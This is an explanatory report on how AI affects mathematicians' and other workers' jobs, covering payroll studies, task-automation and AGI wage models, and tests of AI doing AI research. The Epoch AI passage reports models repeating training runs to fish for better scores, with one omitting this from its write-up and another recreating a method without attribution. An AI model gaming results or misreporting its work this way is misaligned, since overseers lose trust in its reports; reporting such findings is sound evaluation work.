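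András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician who admits he fears for his own job, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that pure mathematicians have often struggled to justify their work to funding agencies. Some results that unexpectedly turned out to be useful have helped their case. But usefulness is now a weaker argument for paying mathematicians' salaries, because a funder who wants useful theorems could spend the money on computing instead.

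Some demand for explanation will remain. Engineers and scientists may need someone to tell them what a new theorem allows them to do, and students will need teachers. In the bottleneck model, these tasks should become more valuable as proofs become easier to produce, as long as machines can't do them. But the time people have to study mathematics limits this demand. Doctors ordered more scans when reading them became faster, but ten times as many theorems would not give anyone ten times as many hours to study them.

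Explaining is already work that people value but may not pay for. Tao's website relies on mathematicians to improve papers that a rich company published. The Simons Foundation has started a $15 million programme to help the field adapt, with money, tools and computing from Anthropic and OpenAI. That sum would pay 100 people $150,000 each for one year, but the programme spends at least part of it on workshops and access to AI.

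### Whose name goes on the proof

Mathematicians get jobs largely through credit for what they have proved, so the dispute over authorship is partly about pay. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorses, calls for action on the challenges AI creates for mathematical research, but Torres reports that mathematicians have not yet agreed on rules for credit. Anthropic's paper on the invariant subspace problem credits Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities call the Riemann proof Alpöge's and congratulate him, while Rubinstein credits Alpöge and Claude together.

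Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to make authors disclose in detail how they used AI. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, goes further and would give no credit for anything in a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Authors would still get credit for contributions such as choosing the problem, creating concepts and taking responsibility for the result. A market would treat their work similarly, since nobody pays extra for a sum done without a calculator. Under Guo's proposal, authors would also get less credit as AI models improve.

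Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose judging job candidates less by their papers and more by talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring. They report that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human help, so universities can no longer learn much about a candidate from a list of publications. Their proposal would help a university find people who understand mathematics, but not decide how many of them to hire.

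### An endless supply of problems

O'Reilly's third premise, that problems won't run out, is as true in mathematics as anywhere, but in 2026 people were not the only ones solving them. The fourth premise is now false for at least some of the hardest proofs. Alpöge's guidance may well have been necessary for the Riemann hypothesis in November, but the solution to the invariant subspace problem, which people had also failed to solve for decades, needed much less human help.

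These results are too recent to have had much effect on the hiring of mathematicians, many of whom are also paid to teach. But their pay now depends on whether somebody wants their teaching, judgement or explanations, and the number of open problems is a poor guide to that demand.

Mathematics may be a special case, however. A computer can check a formal proof cheaply and with near certainty, so an AI can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. Developers can also train it on an enormous number of problems without paying a person to mark each answer. Most other fields have no such test, so a person still has to judge whether the work is good.

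Mathematicians also don't need to wait for an experiment. Lean's users could certify 17 million lines in a day, while a drug trial that tests a year of treatment can't finish in less than a year. Alpöge didn't need a licence, a building site or a willing patient, and a wrong proof would have harmed nobody. Each of these requirements gives radiologists and electricians some protection from automation.

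Even in mathematics, automatic checking covers only part of the work. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the theorem is interesting or its explanation clear. AI may improve more slowly at finding interesting theorems and explaining them clearly, because it has to learn this from human opinions, which are slower to collect and often conflict.

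## Software and AI research: what happens to jobs when AI does the tasks

Software is better evidence about employment than mathematics, because companies employ millions of programmers, while few people make a living by proving theorems. AI agents, programs that carry out long series of steps by themselves, now write much of the code that programmers used to write. Similar programs draft reports for accountants and answer customers' complaints. If people lost their jobs whenever AI took over their tasks, these occupations should be shrinking.

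On the whole, software jobs aren't disappearing. Software developers make up a growing share of American employment, and they spend more of their time deciding what the AI should build, checking the result and fitting it into products. People trying to get their first job seem to be the ones struggling.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs the payroll for about one in six American workers. Three economists at Stanford University used its records to compare occupations by their AI exposure, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones, even after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. (Miners used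 to take canaries underground because gas harmed the birds first.)

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extended the records to June 2026 and found a wider gap than a year earlier. GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* reports a sample of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and gives the totals for all ages.

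| Group of workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths of occupations | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| All ages, most exposed occupations | +4% |
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |

Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell by 11 per cent. If it had kept pace with the rest, it would have grown by 10 per cent, so it is now 19 per cent below that level (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, this gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

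Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the gap does not mean that AI has destroyed 19 per cent of these jobs. If a graduate cannot find work as a programmer and becomes a care aide, she has a job, but the gap widens twice, because the more exposed group loses a worker and the less exposed group gains one.

Employers seem to have hired fewer beginners rather than laid people off, and base pay has changed much less than employment. The falls occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that employment of young people has fallen in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while employment of experienced workers has risen in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through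 practice. This would make sense if AI were the cause, since language models learn mainly from text.

### Studies that find little effect

Most other American evidence is less alarming. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel et al., 2025) found no "discernible disruption" of the broader labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. A review by Brookings, a think tank in Washington, notes that the mix of occupations has been changing about as fast as it did after the arrival of commercial computers and the commercial internet. It also describes a study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who used a government household survey and found that unemployment had risen less among workers in occupations exposed to AI than among other workers. This result held under several measures of exposure.

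Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. Anthropic benefits from reassuring news about jobs, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026).

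In a Census Bureau survey, most firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment, and more reported an increase than a decrease. Of the firms using AI, 44 per cent said it helped with work an employee already did, 10 per cent said it did a task an employee used to do, and 11 per cent said it introduced a task nobody had been doing. These percentages count firms rather than jobs. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) find that companies adopting more AI tend to hire, including at entry level, but a company may both buy AI and hire people because business is good.

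*The Economist* estimates that AI has created about a million American jobs, compared with roughly 200,000 lay-offs that employers have attributed to it since mid-2023. Part of the gain comes from building and equipping data centres, where five industries have added about 320,000 jobs beyond their previous trend. Much of that work ends once construction is finished, as it does with solar farms.

### Why economists read the data differently

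Part of the disagreement is about what to count. American household surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer. If AI mainly stops employers from hiring beginners, unemployment among exposed workers can stay low while fewer people enter their occupations. McCrory's finding and the Stanford gap could therefore both be real.

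Averages can also hide the effect. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 hold 8 per cent of the jobs in an occupation. A 19 per cent shortfall among them would be only about 1.5 per cent of the occupation's jobs, which a year of ordinary growth might offset. The government's household survey is too small to give reliable figures for narrow age groups at each level of exposure. ADP has enough records for this, but its customers are not a random sample of employers, and the gaps in its data are larger than those in national surveys.

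The Google economists Iscenko and Millet found that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI started to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and they blame rising interest rates. Other critics blame the spread of remote work or technology firms that hired too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap has continued to widen long after interest rates peaked. It also remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or control for interest rates and remote work.

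Researchers disagree about which jobs are exposed to AI. Several clerical occupations, for example, rank high on what AI could do for them but low on how much their workers use it.

A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. But the Stanford economists say they cannot establish how much of the gap AI has caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used. When they adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring, as they did for the original figure of 13 per cent, their estimates have also become more sensitive to technical choices. It seems fairly clear that AI had not reduced total employment by mid-2026. AI probably explains part of the shortage of openings for beginners, though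 this is not established.

### Why a job can outlast most of its tasks

Employment can hold up for a long time while machines take over tasks, for a reason that has little to do with economics. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, assume that a job needs a person until machines can do all of its core tasks. Let β (beta) be the share of all tasks that machines do, and τ (tau) the number of core tasks in a job. If whether a machine can do one task reveals nothing about the others, then

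probability that the job is fully automated = β^τ

If 95 per cent of tasks are automated, a job with ten core tasks has about a 60 per cent chance of being fully automated (0.95 to the power of ten), so about 40 per cent of such jobs still need a person.

| Core tasks in the job | 50% of tasks automated | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 3% | 33% | 77% | 95% |
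| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | Almost none | 1% | 36% | 82% |

When machines do half of all tasks, only one in a thousand ten-task jobs has disappeared. Most of the losses come as the share of tasks done by machines rises from 80 to 99 per cent. We would therefore expect steady employment in the first years of AI even if most jobs eventually disappear, so steady employment is weak evidence that they won't.

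The assumption that tasks are independent is probably false, because tasks in the same job tend to resemble each other. A machine that can translate a contract can probably translate the covering letter too. Suppose half of all jobs are desk jobs in which machines do 95 per cent of tasks, and the other half are manual jobs in which they do 5 per cent. Machines then do half of all tasks, as in the table's first column of results. But if each job has ten tasks, 60 per cent of desk jobs are fully automated, which is 30 per cent of all jobs instead of 0.1 per cent. An average over the whole economy can therefore obscure how many jobs are fully automated in one kind of work.

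The formula also counts a job as unchanged even if only one of its tasks still needs a human. At 95 per cent automation, the surviving ten-task jobs have on average about 1.25 human tasks each. If each task takes the same time and employers can regroup tasks, one person could do the human work left in eight of these jobs. Demand would have to grow eightfold to keep all eight people busy.

Regrouping is not always possible, because the tasks in most jobs "must be performed together", as Garicano, Li and Wu write in a book quoted by Chicago Booth Review. If the dental receptionist's only remaining task were calming nervous patients, she still couldn't do it in eight waiting rooms at once. Each surgery would have to decide whether that task alone was worth a full wage.

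Edhan and Hellman conclude that average income per remaining job need not fall as machines approach 100 per cent of tasks, because the direct effect of further automation is to reduce the number of jobs with people in them and total labour income in the same proportion. Average income per job can even grow without limit while total labour income shrinks to nothing, if AI makes the remaining workers productive enough. Salary surveys would then show rising pay but miss the lost income, because they leave out everyone without a job. Nothing in the model explains what would stop those people from competing for the remaining jobs and bidding down the pay.

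### Choosing goals and checking results

If AI does the tasks in a job, people may still decide what to do and judge whether the AI has done it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call this arrangement a "sandwich", with machine execution between human intent and human verification. They expect checking to be the scarce input, because the cost of getting a machine to do a task falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of checking depends on human time and experience. Suppose a report takes ten hours to write and three to check. If AI writes reports instantly, one person can check a little over three in the ten hours it used to take to write one, and a faster AI would not increase that number.

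This helps to explain why AI caught on first in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the result within seconds. Mathematics is not limited by human checking, because a computer can check a formal proof.

A shortage of checking does not guarantee jobs for checkers, however. Catalini and colleagues identify a large class of tasks that machines can do cheaply but that cost too much for people to verify. A firm may still profit from using the unchecked output if somebody else suffers from the mistakes. The firm may then have no reason to pay for checking that society needs, just as the owner of the factory with the gas boiler had no reason to pay for heat pumps.

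The supply of people who can check AI's work could also shrink if AI takes over the routine work on which beginners learn, a problem that hospitals may face too. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop", and the Stanford payroll data might show its early stage. Meanwhile, experts who are still employed may write down what they know in a form that helps train their replacements.

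The economists warn that if one AI system checks another with the same blind spots, the two would agree on wrong answers. The warning is sensible, but their paper is theoretical and does not measure how often this would happen.

### Ten economists instead of thirty-five

The White House Council of Economic Advisers employs about 35 people to advise the president and write reports. Furman chaired the council from 2013 to early 2017. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he says he thinks about ten people with AI could now do most of what it did then. He had earlier told a reporter that he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose today's AI over 20 of its staff, a remark that upset many of his friends and former colleagues.

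Furman also worked there as a junior in the 1990s, tracking economic data, writing memos and helping with speeches. He believes AI could do 95 per cent of that job under the direction of senior people. The rest was looking after the economist Joseph Stiglitz on trips, which once meant finding him a new tie after a spill. AI could not do the chair's job, because it is mostly attending meetings, testifying to Congress and briefing the president.

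Furman thinks the risk depends on the tasks people do, not on their talent or rank. The National Economic Council, also in the White House, hires similar young people, but they run meetings and build coalitions, so he considers most of them safer than some senior economists at his old workplace. In his account, the tasks that remain for people include, as well as choosing and checking, persuading others and answering for advice, which a president or a congressional committee may want from a person even if AI wrote the analysis.

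The estimate rests on one experienced man's judgement rather than a test. If it is right, the council would have to produce about three and a half times as much economic advice to keep all 35 people busy, and presidents have limited time to read it. Furman says that reproducing the council's past work is the less important question, since a larger staff with AI might do things the council never attempted. He also worries about people who learn by doing the junior work, as he did before he became chair.

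Arvind Narayanan made the hopeful case to AI researchers in Seoul in July 2026, in a keynote published in his newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. He says that people who expect AI to replace them within a few years should try to get rich before their skills lose their value, while those who expect it to amplify them should spend that time developing judgement, taste and skills that complement AI. Narayanan bets on amplification, and argues that anyone who wrongly bets on replacement will have wasted perhaps the best time in history to learn. He also wants researchers to limit what they hand over to AI, because simply accepting that it will do much of their work could provoke a stronger political backlash.

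His advice may well be right for an individual, but the distinction between amplifying and replacing is less sharp for a workforce. If Furman's ten economists did the work of 35, AI would have amplified those ten and replaced the other 25.

### Whether AI can do AI research

AI research is a good test of these ideas because companies have strong reasons to automate it and many of its experiments run on computers. The *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (November 2026) reports that AI agents already write code, repair systems and run experiments at AI companies. They also propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

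The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, SDPO, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to beat a strong existing method, and gave each model 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Neither had seen the SDPO paper.

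Sol's best method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous count, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when the researchers compared methods over equal times. Fable 5 made no useful improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs so that luck would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described some of these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. People had to check every result, which supports Catalini and colleagues' view that people's work would shift to checking.

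Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper still did not fully match its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly recreating SDPO without attribution. So the models had difficulty implementing an idea as well as coming up with one. However, Epoch tested only one invention, and it says recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used a less clear-cut kind of problem. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for the model, additional money for chips, and full web access. The papers' authors then graded the results.

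The agents did all the engineering without help. But the graders gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways.

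Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the results complicate the idea that people will keep the work of setting goals and checking results. People had chosen the goal, and the agents failed at smaller choices within it, such as when to start again. Checking was less of a problem than one might expect, since automated reviews never recommended accepting the agents' papers and raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded to these reviews by adding caveats instead of improving the research.

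Despite these failures, there is evidence that AI is already speeding up research a good deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range: 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

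AI can double the speed of research without being able to run a whole project. Benjamin Jones's formula for research tasks implies that taking over a little under a third of the work would be enough, if AI did that part extremely well and the money saved went into the rest. The remaining tasks then fill more of the researchers' day. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that such tasks could limit OpenAI's progress. Computing capacity could too, and hiring more people would not relieve a shortage of chips.

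People may already play a small part in choosing research directions. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that humans made a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its research. A laboratory doesn't need many people to make so few decisions, even if they matter more than all the others.

### Three scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Charles Jones and their co-authors, including McCrory, work out what different rates of progress would do to jobs. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not offer them as predictions. Anthropic published the paper through its Anthropic Institute in September 2026.

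They divide American workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 per cent of people, and all the others. AI affects only the cognitive ones directly. Tasks are complements, with σ at 0.5. The main assumptions for 2030 are:

| Assumption | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
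| How much of that work uses AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where it does | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated one | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all tasks done with AI, which is 4, 12 or 30 per cent. The model then produces these results:

| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
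|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because their share of income falls from about 60 to 45 per cent but the economy is a third larger. Owners of capital get all of the growth. Among workers, the bottleneck effect moves income from offices to building sites, kitchens and care homes, where labour has become scarce.

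Unemployment rises because displaced workers can't easily move to the occupations where the money is going. When unemployed managers and professionals find work, only about 10 per cent take a job outside the cognitive occupations, compared with 28 per cent of sales and office workers. Korinek and colleagues assume such moves get harder as AI displaces more people at once. They also assume wages in cognitive occupations fall slowly, so employers cut staff as well as pay.

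Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Payroll records up to June 2026 fit all of them, so we cannot tell from the calm in the labour market so far which one we are in. When the economists surveyed 10,980 American adults, the median answers implied something close to the substantial scenario, which is the middle one.

The division into two groups is crude. It puts registered nurses with managers and programmers, although much of a nurse's work is physical, and it treats everyone in a group as earning the same wage. The model also leaves out the possibility that unemployed people spend less and so put others out of work, which would make the extreme scenario worse.

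The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which matters more for manual workers. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for that reason. The 34 per cent rise in pay for electricians and care aides therefore depends on robots remaining unable to do their work.

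## If machines could do every task

Some economists have asked what would happen to work if machines could do every task, including the physical ones. People usually call such technology artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions vary. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) defines AGI by what it could do in the economy and works out where jobs, wages and growth would end up in the long run. (Restrepo, Acemoglu's co-author on the task-based model, discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) His results contradict O'Reilly's premise that solving problems takes human labour, but wages fare better in them than one might expect.

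### Two premises

Restrepo measures the work of machines in units of computing capacity, or compute. For physical tasks he also counts the energy that the machines use, and he assumes that computers can control whatever equipment the task requires. The amount of a task that the economy completes is then

X = L + Q/α

L is the work people do, Q is the compute that machines spend on the task, and α (alpha) is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. If α is 20, 100 units of compute replace five units of human work. If α is infinite, machines cannot do the task with any amount of compute.

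The first premise is that α eventually becomes finite for every task. AGI in this sense means knowing how to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of compute. That amount could still be so large that people keep doing some of the work. For example, barbers would keep their jobs if cutting one person's hair took an entire data centre, even though the definition would be met.

The second premise is that total compute is limited at any moment but grows without end. According to Restrepo, the world's computers could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and 10²¹ when he was writing. He cites an estimate that the total could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. He does not say when either premise would come true.

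### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo sorts work by what would happen to it if the economy grew without limit. Either the economy needs unlimited amounts of bottleneck work, or each additional unit becomes more valuable without limit. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the economy keeps growing, and its value per unit levels off.

His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, advancing science, feeding and sheltering people, delivering goods, maintaining infrastructure and keeping order. Supplementary work might include hospitality, literature, arts and crafts, design, customer support and the work of the courts. He suspects that academic economics is supplementary too. He argues that people would value such work but wouldn't treat a smaller supply of it as a crisis.

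This definition of a bottleneck is broader than the one in the earlier models. In the two-task economy with σ at 2, output could grow without people working more, but each hour of their work rose in value without limit. Restrepo would call that bottleneck work. A task counts as supplementary only if people would not pay ever-higher prices for it, however rich they became.

In the long run, machines do at least part of the work in every bottleneck. Once both premises hold, output can grow without limit, because people could spread the growing supply of compute over every task. For example, as output grows, either energy production must keep growing or the value of each additional unit of energy must keep rising. If production must keep growing, a fixed number of people cannot do all the work, so machines must do some of it. If the value of each unit keeps rising, it eventually exceeds the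 value of what the compute needed to produce it could produce elsewhere, so the owners of that compute earn more by switching it to energy. The same reasoning applies to science and every other bottleneck.

People may keep working alongside machines in these fields, but growth no longer depends on human labour. O'Reilly expected machines to make the goods while people dealt with disease, climate change and other great problems. But in Restrepo's model, the more an economy needs a problem solved, the stronger the reason to use machines to solve it, and the economy could grow without the work left only to people. He imagines compute going to fusion energy or asteroid defence while much of today's job market stays the same because automating it isn't worth the compute.

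Supplementary work is not safe from automation, though. Companies already use AI for customer support because it takes little compute. People keep a supplementary task only when the compute needed to automate it is more useful elsewhere.

### The most a worker can earn

Let A be the value of what one more unit of compute can produce. Replacing a worker in a task then costs A × α, so no employer will pay more than that for a person to do it. Most people can do several tasks, and in the long run they can earn most in the one that takes the most compute to replace. Restrepo calls the compute for that task the worker's compute-equivalent units, or CEU, and shows that

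wage ≤ A × CEU

People whose best task is one that machines also do earn exactly what it would cost to have machines do the same work. People who do supplementary tasks that machines don't do earn less than that, because firms would use machines if the workers cost more.

Suppose calming nervous patients is the hardest part of a dental receptionist's job to automate, and a machine would need 50 units of compute to do it for an hour. If each unit could earn 40p elsewhere, the machine would cost the surgery £20 an hour. The receptionist might earn up to £20 an hour but no more, however much the patients appreciate her.

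A small economy of 100 people illustrates how this affects pay over time. Everyone can do either desk work or physical work. One unit of compute can replace one person in desk work, while physical work takes four units per person. Output is the square root of the product of desk work and physical work, so both are bottlenecks.

| What machines can do | Units of compute | Output | Pay per person | Workers' share of income |
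|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Desk work only | 1,600 | 400 | 2 | 50% |
| Both kinds of work | 1,600 | 500 | 1 | 20% |
| Both kinds of work | 40,000 | 10,100 | 1 | 1% |

While machines can do only desk work, everyone moves to physical work and earns four times as much as before. Once machines can also do physical work, pay halves, although total output rises by a quarter. After that, each person earns as much as four units of compute can produce, and pay stays at that level while the economy grows to twenty times its size.

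Restrepo distinguishes two routes to this point. If compute is plentiful and automation is limited by the pace of invention, change is abrupt, and wages drop suddenly when machines become able to do the last task that only a particular group of workers could do. If people already know how to automate everything but compute is scarce, change is gradual and total wages never fall. In this case, pay in the example would rise from 0.5 to 1 without ever reaching 2. The real path could mix the two, with sudden losses for some workers and large temporary gains for those whose tasks machines can't yet do.

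In the model, pay does not fall towards zero as AI improves. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for every task, replacing a worker would take half as much compute, but each unit of compute could also produce twice as much elsewhere, so the worker's maximum pay would stay the same. It falls only if automating that worker's own task comes to need less compute relative to other tasks.

Wages may even keep growing. Restrepo extends the model by letting machines do scientific research, which raises the productivity of both people and compute. If compute grows by 10 per cent a year, and this raises productivity by only 5 per cent a year because ideas get harder to find, output grows by about 15 per cent a year and wages by about 5 per cent. He doesn't dwell on the rise in wages, but it follows from his formula for output. Workers' share of income still shrinks because output grows faster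 than wages.

### How small the labour share could become

If each person counts as the compute needed to replace them, workers' share of income cannot exceed their share of all compute:

labour share ≤ (people × CEU) / (total machine compute + people × CEU)

For a sense of scale, Restrepo uses estimates of how much computing a human brain does, which range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 10¹⁶, eight billion people are equivalent to 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second. This gives the following upper limits, with a second column for a higher estimate of the brain:

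| Machine compute (operations a second) | Limit at 10¹⁶ per person | Limit at 10¹⁸ per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 10²⁶ | 44% | 99% |
| 10²⁷ | 7% | 89% |
| 10²⁸ | 0.8% | 44% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.008% | 0.8% |

Restrepo puts current compute at 10²¹ operations a second, which is too low for the limit on workers' share of income to have any effect. Compute would have to double about 23 times to reach 10²⁸. Workers could then receive less than 1 per cent of income, if a human brain is equivalent to 10¹⁶ operations a second.

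Estimates of the brain's compute and energy use are only a rough guide, because the model depends on the compute and energy needed to do people's work. A robot that can rewire a house might need far more or far less than a brain does. But if compute grows without end, a higher requirement only delays the fall of labour's share of income to zero.

### Why total wages could still be higher

Restrepo proves that total wages in the AGI economy are at least as high as in an economy without AGI, even if they are a tiny share of a much larger output. If one worker in a hundred, with the usual mix of skills, moved to a zone without AGI and produced things in the old way, the group could produce as much as it earned before AGI. This is because the model has constant returns to scale, so a hundredth of the inputs produces a hundredth of the output. The rest of the economy would lose output equal to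 the wages the group was earning there. In a competitive market that already gets the most out of its resources, the move cannot raise total output. People must therefore earn at least as much outside the zone as they could inside it.

The proof compares AGI with an economy that has no compute, so it doesn't show that workers would gain from moving to AGI from today's economy. Computers already raise many people's pay, as in the second row of the small economy, where pay later halves but stays above its original level. In *Discussion*, a formal response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also find it unclear whether workers would benefit from moving from partial to full automation. They add that wages have usually fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. The proof is also about total wages, which could rise while some groups lose a great deal.

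The proof fails if land or energy is scarce, because people in the zone and the data centres outside it would need both. Suppose farmers used to grow food worth £100 a day on land that cost them £20 a day in rent, which left £80. If companies building data centres and solar farms push the rent up to £90, the farmers keep only £10, so returning to the old way of life no longer guarantees the old income.

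Restrepo acknowledges this gap but replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, wages and rents combined would still rise. The second point follows from his model, but tenants would benefit little because the gain goes to landowners.

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin press the objection further in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast about the paper. They discuss the picture of a forest where anyone can gather wood, and Benzell points out that a very powerful AI might have used up the wood first. He also worries that investors would stop buying tools for people because machines would make better use of the money. Even so, he puts the chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI at about 70 per cent, and Fradkin puts it at 80 per cent. Benzell is over 90 per cent confident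 that labour's share will fall a long way, perhaps to between 5 and 20 per cent, but he gives less than a 10 per cent chance that it will drop below 1 per cent within the century.

### Comparative advantage

The economics blogger Noah Smith is more hopeful about pay. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs, many similar to today's, because of comparative advantage. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary will still hire one, since every hour he spends typing is an hour he can't spend on deals.

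AI is limited by compute rather than by hours. In an example on Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 to get $1,000, so the human doctor sees the patient even though the AI would produce five times as much value there. Smith says the argument would still hold if compute became more abundant, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for it. If income per person reached $10 million, he suggests, rich people would readily pay $2,000 to see a doctor.

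Restrepo agrees that compute always has other uses, which is why wages in his model stay above zero. But he doesn't think people and machines would keep to separate fields. If machines did all the engineering and no medicine, engineering output would keep growing while medical output stood still, so more engineering would gradually become less valuable and another medical appointment more valuable. Suppose the compute in Smith's example ended up producing $1,500 in either field. Machines would then do both, and the human doctor, who does a fifth as much as the machine, would earn $300. Restrepo points out that David Ricardo's original theory of trade allows for this. When one country is much larger than the other, it produces both goods and sets their relative price.

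The doctor in this example earns more than before, but further growth in compute won't raise the $300. Smith thinks a unit of compute keeps gaining value without limit as the economy grows, but Restrepo disagrees. With constant returns to scale, its value levels off unless something else raises productivity, such as the scientific research in Restrepo's extension. The $2,000 appointment is therefore possible, but comparative advantage alone won't produce it.

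Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage either. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. Smith thinks horses lost out because they competed with other things for city land and for human time and effort. People could lose out in the same way if AI became so valuable that its owners bid up the price of energy beyond what ordinary households could afford.

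When he reposted the essay two years later, Smith stressed that he had said only that plentiful good jobs were possible. They depend on limits that apply to AI and not to people. One possible limit is the difficulty of making chips, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little. Another is a legal limit on the land and energy that data centres may use, which he supports, so his argument for lasting jobs is now partly an argument for regulation.

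### Work that only a person can do

The first premise rules out any work that machines could never do at all. If such work does exist, its effect on pay depends on whether people would pay more and more for it as they got richer. Leaving aside general progress in productivity, there are four possibilities:

| | Machines can do the work | Only people can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Its value keeps rising as the economy grows | Machines take it up, and workers' pay reaches a ceiling | Workers' pay keeps rising |
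| Its value levels off | People may keep it, with a ceiling on their pay | People keep it, but their pay levels off |

Even when a task requires a human, the payment for it can become a shrinking share of the economy. Benzell's example is the *pidyon haben*, a Jewish ceremony in which the parents of a firstborn son give five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. No robot can take the priest's place unless the rabbis allow it. But the payment is fixed in silver, so its share of a growing economy will keep falling unless silver becomes much more valuable.

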